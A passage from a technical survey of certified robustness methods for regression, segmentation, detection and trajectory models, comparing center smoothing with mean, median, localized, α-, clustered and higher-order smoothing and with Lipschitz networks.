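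A decision threshold gives the most direct answer. For the iris scanner, the question is whether the test error plus the certificate stays within 12 pixels, and 2 + 8.7 does. The half-gap rule for embeddings and the guarantee of 80% overlap for face boxes work in the same way. In these cases it no longer matters whether the bound is loose, as long as it is below the threshold. (The 2 pixels are an average, so a designer who wants a strict guarantee would need a limit on the error for each photograph.)

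Reporting R̂ next to ε2 also helps because R̂, unlike the certificate, is measured directly. At h = 2 with a million samples, about 98.5% of the noisy outputs lie within R̂ of the smoothed one. A large R̂ shows that the model is unstable under random noise of that level, even if no attacker could exploit this with a small perturbation.

The input radius is also hard to interpret without a scale. Park and colleagues recommend stating where the noise enters, how large the perturbation is relative to the signal, and what the program does to the noisy input before the model receives it. In one of their tests, clipping noisy recordings of spoken words to the range from −1 to 1 reduced the share with a correct label and a nonzero radius from 92.25% to 80.05%. Clipping cut off parts of the original recording, so the input that reached the classifier differed from the clean recording by about 270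 times the norm of the added noise. The certificates remained valid, but only for the classifier combined with the clipping step. A developer who certifies an image model with clipped pixel values and then deploys it without clipping would have no guarantee for the deployed version.

### Whether a loose certificate is worth having

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A company told it has a "guarantee" may drop other protections, although the guarantee covers only small perturbations measured in one particular way. They also warn that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows where not to search. They therefore recommend that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. An attacker could similarly use center smoothing's certificates to concentrate on inputs with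 a large ε2.

In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. That conclusion is hard to apply to center smoothing, which normally returns a value of ε2 for every input. The nearest equivalent would be a very large ε2, but this may come from the multiplier, a few rare outputs or harmless scatter in thousands of dimensions.

Loose certificates can be defended because they overestimate how far the output can move rather than underestimate it. If the proof and its assumptions hold, the true movement is at most ε2, however crude the steps in the proof. Kumar and Goldstein call their certificates meaningful on this basis, and their best evidence is the face detector. Its certified distance of less than 0.2 rules out a missing box and a box around the wrong part of the picture. If the true limit were 0.05, the certificate would be four times too large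 but would still exclude both failures.

This defense works only if the failures that matter are large in the chosen distance. A missing box is at distance 1, the maximum. An erased lesion changes the image by only 0.6% of the maximum Euclidean distance, so a factor of 3 in the bound determines whether the certificate is useful. A loose bound is therefore much more useful for boxes than for medical images, even if the proof loses the same factor in both.

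Cullen and colleagues accept that any certified improvement adds some security, even if it is incomplete, but they expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit, especially once people without technical training rely on such systems. They present this as likely but do not test it. Their argument also concerns how companies describe certificates, and clearly stating ε1, the distance and the threshold would answer much of it.

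Another objection is the amount of computation required, which may or may not be justified depending on the guarantee a user needs. Center smoothing provides a guarantee with 99% reliability for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest that a guarantee about the average over future inputs could be enough for many classifiers. In their ImageNet experiment, they used a substitute test that needs less computation and allowed it to wrongly approve at most 5% of inputs on average. The test approved 56.11% of images with one network run per image, while randomized smoothing certified 70.06% with 1,950 runs per image. A photo service might accept that exchange, but the average guarantee would not protect a patient whose scan was wrongly approved.

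## Other certificates and what they require

Center smoothing needs only a distance between outputs. Most alternatives need outputs that can be added, sorted or split into parts, and some use this extra structure to prove much smaller bounds.

### Averaging the outputs

Mean smoothing returns the average output g(x) over the noisy copies of x. The bound on its movement comes from the overlap of two clouds of noise, one around x and one around x′, whose centers are ε1 apart. Imagine a flat cut through the input space, halfway between the centers. The cloud around x′ has a share Φ(h/2) of its copies on its own side of the cut, where h = ε1/σ as before. The cloud around x has only 1 − Φ(h/2) there. The difference is

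T = 2Φ(h/2) − 1 = erf(h/(2√2)),

which is the share of each cloud that the other does not match. For example, T is 0.38 at h = 1.

The matched part contributes equally to both averages, as in Wang and Kong's argument for attribution maps. Let a be the average output over the unmatched part of the cloud around x, and b the average over the unmatched part around x′. The smoothed output then moves by exactly T(b − a). If no two outputs are more than D apart, neither are a and b, so

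‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ D · erf(h/(2√2)).

The values 19.04 and 37.69 in the image experiments come from this formula. Kumar and Goldstein write D as the largest output norm plus the smallest, which is not always correct. For example, a model might return M or −M almost everywhere and 0 in a thin strip between the two regions. The smallest norm is then 0, so their formula bounds the average's movement by MT, but the average can move by almost 2MT. Their values are still right, because both versions of the factor equal √d for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

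The proof adds and subtracts outputs, so they must be vectors, and their average must make sense as an output. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) mentions a detector that finds two different boxes on different noisy copies of an image. The average of the two boxes may not contain any object.

The proof also needs a finite D. Suppose a model returns 1,000 on one in a million noisy copies of x, and 0 on the others. At h = 2, the Gaussian bound allows a perturbation to raise the share of these rare outputs to about 0.3%, which moves the average by about 3. If the rare output were a million, the average would move by about 3,000. The center stays at 0 in both cases. A user who draws 10,000 samples at x has a 99% chance of missing the rare output.

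If the outputs are single numbers with known limits, the bound can be tighter when it accounts for where the average lies between those limits. For outputs between 0 and 100 with an average of 5, few of the noisy outputs can be large. At h = 1, the formula Chiang and colleagues use bounds the new average between 0.4 and 26, while the overlap bound alone would let it rise to 43.

### Medians of separate coordinates

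Chiang and colleagues avoid the need for limits by taking the median of each output coordinate separately. As with CertSR, each median stays between the Φ(−h) and Φ(h) quantiles of its original noisy values. For the weighted sum w·x from the previous section, these quantiles are exactly ε1 below and above the median, so the bound equals the true largest movement. With several coordinates, the guarantee is a box instead of a ball, and its corners can be far from its center. For the identity function on 3,072 values, each median moves by at most ε1, but the corners are 55ε1 from the center, nearly the 57ε1 that Theorem 1 allows. The medians may also form an impossible output. For example, the medians of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are (0, 0, 0), which has no direction and is therefore useless as an embedding. Each coordinate must also mean the same thing in every output. Detectors list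 bounding boxes in no fixed order, so Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes and group them by label or location before taking medians.

### Localized smoothing for many labels

A segmentation model labels every pixel of a photograph, for example as road, person or sky. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) certify how many of these labels stay the same under any single perturbation. Their method uses the fact that a pixel's label often depends mainly on nearby pixels.

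They divide the picture into a grid and smooth the labels of each cell separately, with little noise in that cell and more noise in distant ones. Each label is the winner of a majority vote, and it cannot change as long as

Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/σᵢ² < Φ⁻¹(q)²,

where σᵢ is the noise level at input coordinate i and q is the label's share of the vote. A change in a distant cell counts for little because the noise there is large.

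An attacker who wants to change labels in several cells has to change them all with one perturbation. Suppose a picture has two cells, the noise level is 0.1 in a label's own cell and 1.0 in the other cell, and every label wins 99% of the vote. Breaking the certificates in one cell takes a perturbation of size 0.233, and breaking them in both takes at least 0.327. For any size in between, half of the labels are safe, although the attacker can choose which half. Certifying each label separately would miss this, because each label is vulnerable on its own.

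For a whole image, a linear program finds how an attacker could divide the perturbation budget to break the most certificates. In one setting, separate certificates guaranteed nothing beyond a perturbation of 0.45, and the linear program extended the range to 1.15.

Center smoothing can certify the same models if the distance between two segmentations is the number of pixels with different labels. Schuchardt and colleagues tested this with the sample-point center, so the certificate is 3R̂ pixels. The certificate limits how many labels can change, but not which ones, so Schuchardt and colleagues assume the attacker changes correct labels first. If 80% of the labels are correct and the certificate allows 30% of all labels to change, the certified accuracy is 50%.

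The comparison used 100 photographs from the Pascal-VOC dataset and two measures. Mean intersection over union (mIOU) is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. The average certified radius measures how large a perturbation can be while the correct labels are guaranteed not to change. SegCertify, the third method in the comparison, takes a separate majority vote for every pixel, with the same noise everywhere.

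On a network that could use only one quarter of the picture at a time, localized smoothing and SegCertify both beat center smoothing. For any center smoothing noise level, each had a setting with both a higher mIOU and a larger average radius. Localized smoothing matched SegCertify's mIOU, and its average radius was larger by up to 22.4 "p.p." (an unclear unit for a distance).

Much of center smoothing's disadvantage probably comes from differences among the noisy outputs. Suppose there are two possible labels and each pixel independently gets the wrong one on 10% of the noisy copies. The majority vote at every pixel is then correct, with a certified radius of about 1.28σ. But two noisy segmentations typically differ in 18% of their pixels, so R̂ is about 18%, and center smoothing's guarantee allows more than half of the labels to change even for a tiny perturbation. Real errors tend to occur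 in patches, which makes the contrast less extreme.

The sampling margin also limits the radius that center smoothing can certify. Even if all 153,600 samples in this experiment are used to estimate R̂, the published margin allows no certificate beyond 2.51σ. For pictures of 166 by 250 pixels, a majority vote at each pixel with the same number of samples can certify up to about 3.7σ, even after allowing for errors in all 41,500 votes.

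Localized smoothing did not always beat the simpler vote. On an unrestricted network with a grid of 15 cells, SegCertify with σ = 0.1 had an mIOU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24. A localized version had an mIOU 6.1 percentage points higher and a radius of 0.25, but it needed 15 times as many noisy pictures because each cell has its own noise. With equally many pictures, SegCertify did better at most accuracy levels. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, localized smoothing did better only for models with an mIOU of 21% or less.

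Schuchardt and colleagues also test localized smoothing on labeling papers in citation networks, where they compare it with an earlier vote-based method instead of center smoothing. On the Citeseer network, localized smoothing raised accuracy by up to about 7 percentage points and the average radius up to threefold against an attacker who deletes the papers' attributes. On Cora-ML, it increased the radius by at least 50% but lowered accuracy by 8.6%. The gains were much smaller against an attacker who adds attributes, and for one model they disappeared.

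Sampling takes most of the computing time. For the unrestricted network, 153,600 runs took 70 seconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, and each linear program took 1.8 seconds.

### Keeping a prediction in an accepted range

In regression, where a model predicts numbers, a user may know in advance which outputs are acceptable. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, turn this into a certificate for a single run of the base model on a noisy input. If a share p of the noisy outputs around x are acceptable, a run on a noisy copy of x′ gives an acceptable output with probability at least P, provided that

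ε1 ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

For p = 0.99 and P = 0.9, this covers perturbations up to 1.04σ. Any rule can define which outputs are acceptable, even one that violates the triangle inequality, because the accepted region stays fixed. In that respect, the method is more general than center smoothing. At P = ½, its condition is the same as the one Theorem 1 places on the ball of radius R. Center smoothing then uses the triangle inequality to get from "most outputs stay in the ball" to "the smoothed output stays nearby". Without that step, the user gets one noisy prediction, which at P = 0.9 may fail 10% of the time.

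Combining several runs reduces this failure rate, but a plain average is too sensitive to outliers to do so reliably. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues therefore sort the n values for each output coordinate, remove a fraction α from each end and average the rest. The result is the mean when α = 0 and becomes the median as α approaches one half.

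If at most αn of the n values are unacceptable, trimming removes them all, even if they are all at the same end. The remaining values lie in the accepted range, and so does their average, because the range is an interval. The trimmed average therefore succeeds at least as often as no more than αn of the n runs fail. With 50 runs that each succeed 90% of the time, this lower bound is 94% for α = 0.15 and 99% for α = 0.2.

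Trimming also increases the certified input radius. If 99% of the clean noisy outputs are acceptable and the user wants 99% reliability under attack, a single noisy run has a certified radius of zero. Averaging 50 runs with α = 0.2 gives about 1.04σ, and trimming all but the middle two values gives about 1.9σ. Less trimming may still make the predictions more accurate, so Miri Rekavandi and colleagues treat α as a trade-off. They tested the method on models that locate a camera from a photograph. They suggest that a user might accept an error of 0.5 meters in a scene 100 meters across.

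This guarantee requires values that can be sorted and averaged, so it does not cover arbitrary metrics. It also applies to each output coordinate separately. If each of three position coordinates is acceptable with probability 99%, all three are acceptable with probability at least 97%. For 100 coordinates, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0%.

α-smoothing is also one of the methods that measure change from the base model's output. According to *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, moving the accepted range to the smoothed output invalidates the proof. The triangle inequality offers a partial remedy. If the clean and attacked predictions both lie within 0.5 meters of the same point, they are within 1 meter of each other. The distance doubles, as it does in Theorem 1, and the two failure probabilities add up.

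### Predictions that fall into groups

Averages are especially misleading when a model predicts several different possible outcomes. For example, a car at an intersection may turn in front of an oncoming vehicle or wait for it to pass. The average of the two paths is a half-turn that no driver would make.

Averaging can still reduce the damage from attacks. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this, without computing certificates, in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They attacked Trajectron++, a network that forecasts the paths of vehicles. On recordings from German roundabouts, changing a car's past path by up to 0.25 meters raised the average forecast error from 0.12 to 4.99 meters. Averaging 20 noisy forecasts reduced the error under attack to 1.41 meters, but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 to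 0.34 meters.

Center smoothing with the sample-point center avoids the half-turn because it always returns a path the model produced. But the path it returns can change abruptly. Suppose 52% of the noisy forecasts are turns, 48% are waits, and the two paths are 20 meters apart. At h = 0.1, a perturbation can reduce the share of turns to 48%, which switches the center to waiting. The ball must contain 54% of the clean outputs, so it has to include some waits. Even with exact probabilities, the certificate is about 40 meters.

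*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) divides the outputs into clusters, takes a trimmed average within each, and returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to the cluster's share of the samples. In the example, it would return the turn about 52% of the time and the wait about 48%. A small perturbation changes these percentages slightly instead of reversing the answer.

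The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the returned prediction lies in one of several boxes, one for each cluster the user includes. Three things have to go right for a given cluster and its box:

- enough of the N samples fall into the cluster,
- trimming removes every sample in the cluster that lies outside the box,
- the final random draw picks the cluster.

The bound multiplies the three probabilities for each possible number of samples in the cluster and adds the products. A perturbation can also change the clusters' shares, so the bound assumes the least favorable shares that the Gaussian bound permits. With several clusters, finding these shares exactly is a hard optimization problem, so Figueiredo and colleagues instead use a linear program that gives a slightly lower but still valid probability.

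This guarantee differs from a bound on distance. An attacker may still change which maneuver the method returns, and two runs on the same clean input may disagree. A self-driving car would have to plan for both maneuvers. The method also needs vector outputs, because it trims each coordinate separately and the certified regions are axis-aligned boxes.

In a driving simulator, clustering brought the predicted distribution of paths 27% closer to the true one than α-smoothing did, measured by Wasserstein distance (the average distance the predictions must move to match the true outcomes). For a controller that flies a quadrotor around obstacles, clustering cut collisions by 90% compared with earlier randomized smoothing. Both results measure prediction quality, not the size of the certified regions.

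### Using the variance and the slope

The methods for accepted ranges use only the share of outputs inside a region. The previous section applied the bounds from *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* to the linear example. These bounds instead use the variance C of the noisy outputs and the slope of their average. The version that uses only the variance follows from a short argument.

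Let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely a noisy input is around x′ than around x. Weighting the outputs around x by L gives the average around x′, so the movement g(x′) − g(x) is the average of (f − g(x))(L − 1) over the noisy copies of x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the standard deviations of f and L:

|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(e^(h²) − 1).

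For a tolerance ε, the certified input radius is σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)). For a model that predicts the angle of a rotated digit, and whose noisy predictions have a standard deviation of 2°, a tolerance of 0.5° gives a radius of about 0.25σ.

Using the slope of the average increases this radius. Part of the likelihood ratio grows linearly in the direction of the attack, and the slope determines how much that part can contribute, so only the curved remainder needs a worst-case assumption. If the average changes by at most 0.5° when the input moves by σ, the radius in the example rises to about 0.44σ. The worst perturbation points along the slope, so one needs to estimate only the slope's size, not its direction.

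These bounds have no floor, but they grow very quickly with h. At h = 3, the variance bound is already 90√C.

The formulas require no limit on the outputs, but a user must estimate the variance from samples. In the earlier example, where one output in a million is 1,000, the true variance is about 1. A user with 10,000 samples would almost certainly see only zeros, estimate a variance of zero and conclude that the average cannot move. A reliable estimate therefore needs some assumption about rare outputs. A version for bounded outputs also uses the mean and the limits.

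*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* tests the method on synthetic data, rotated digits and age estimation from face photographs. On the digits, using the slope gave significantly larger radii than α-smoothing. The comparison is inexact because the two methods center the accepted range on different outputs.

The paper covers only single numbers, but the variance argument extends to vectors if C is the variance along the direction where the outputs vary most. For the identity function on 3,072 values, C is σ², and the bound at h = 2 is 3.7ε1, compared with 57ε1 for Theorem 1. The variance bound is much smaller because averaging cancels the scatter that enlarges the ball. Neither the scalar nor the vector version works for outputs that can't be averaged.

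### Networks with limited sensitivity

A developer can build a model with a known Lipschitz constant L, such as LipNeXt, instead of adding noise to a finished one. The distance between two outputs of such a model is at most L times the distance between the inputs, a definition Brau and colleagues give for any two metric spaces. The certificate is therefore ε2 = Lε1. It holds with certainty for every input, falls to zero with ε1 and needs only one run of the network. But the developer must design and train the network to limit L. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so layers with a constant of 1 give a network with a constant of at most 1. For an ordinary network, this product is usually too large to be useful, and standard attention layers have no finite constant. The guarantee also depends on how output distance is measured. For a network that outputs MNIST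 digits with L = 1 in Euclidean distance, a perturbation of size 1 can change the total variation distance by up to about 110, out of a maximum of 2,916. A detector that reports or omits a box jumps between two outputs at some input, so it has no finite L.

| Method | Output type | Assumption | Guarantee up to ε1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center smoothing | anything with a distance | symmetry, triangle inequality (possibly relaxed) | output moves at most 3R̂ (more if relaxed) | 20,000 runs per output, a million more per certificate |
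| Mean smoothing | vectors | outputs at most D apart | average moves at most D · erf(h/(2√2)) | thousands of runs |
| Coordinate medians | lists of numbers | matching coordinates | each median stays in an interval | thousands of runs |
| Localized smoothing | many labels | labels depend mostly on nearby inputs, for an advantage over plain voting | minimum number of unchanged labels | 153,600 runs per picture in the tests, plus a linear program |
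| Single noisy run | anything | fixed accepted region | acceptable with probability P | one run per output, many per certificate |
| α-smoothing | numbers | accepted range is an interval | each coordinate acceptable with probability P | tens of runs per output, more per certificate |
| Clustered smoothing | vectors in groups | box-shaped regions | minimum probability of landing in one of the boxes | many runs, clustering and a linear program |
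| Higher-order certificates | single numbers | reliable estimates of variance and slope | average moves at most a computed distance | many runs |
| Lipschitz networks | outputs that vary continuously | known L | output moves at most Lε1, with certainty | one run, special design and training |
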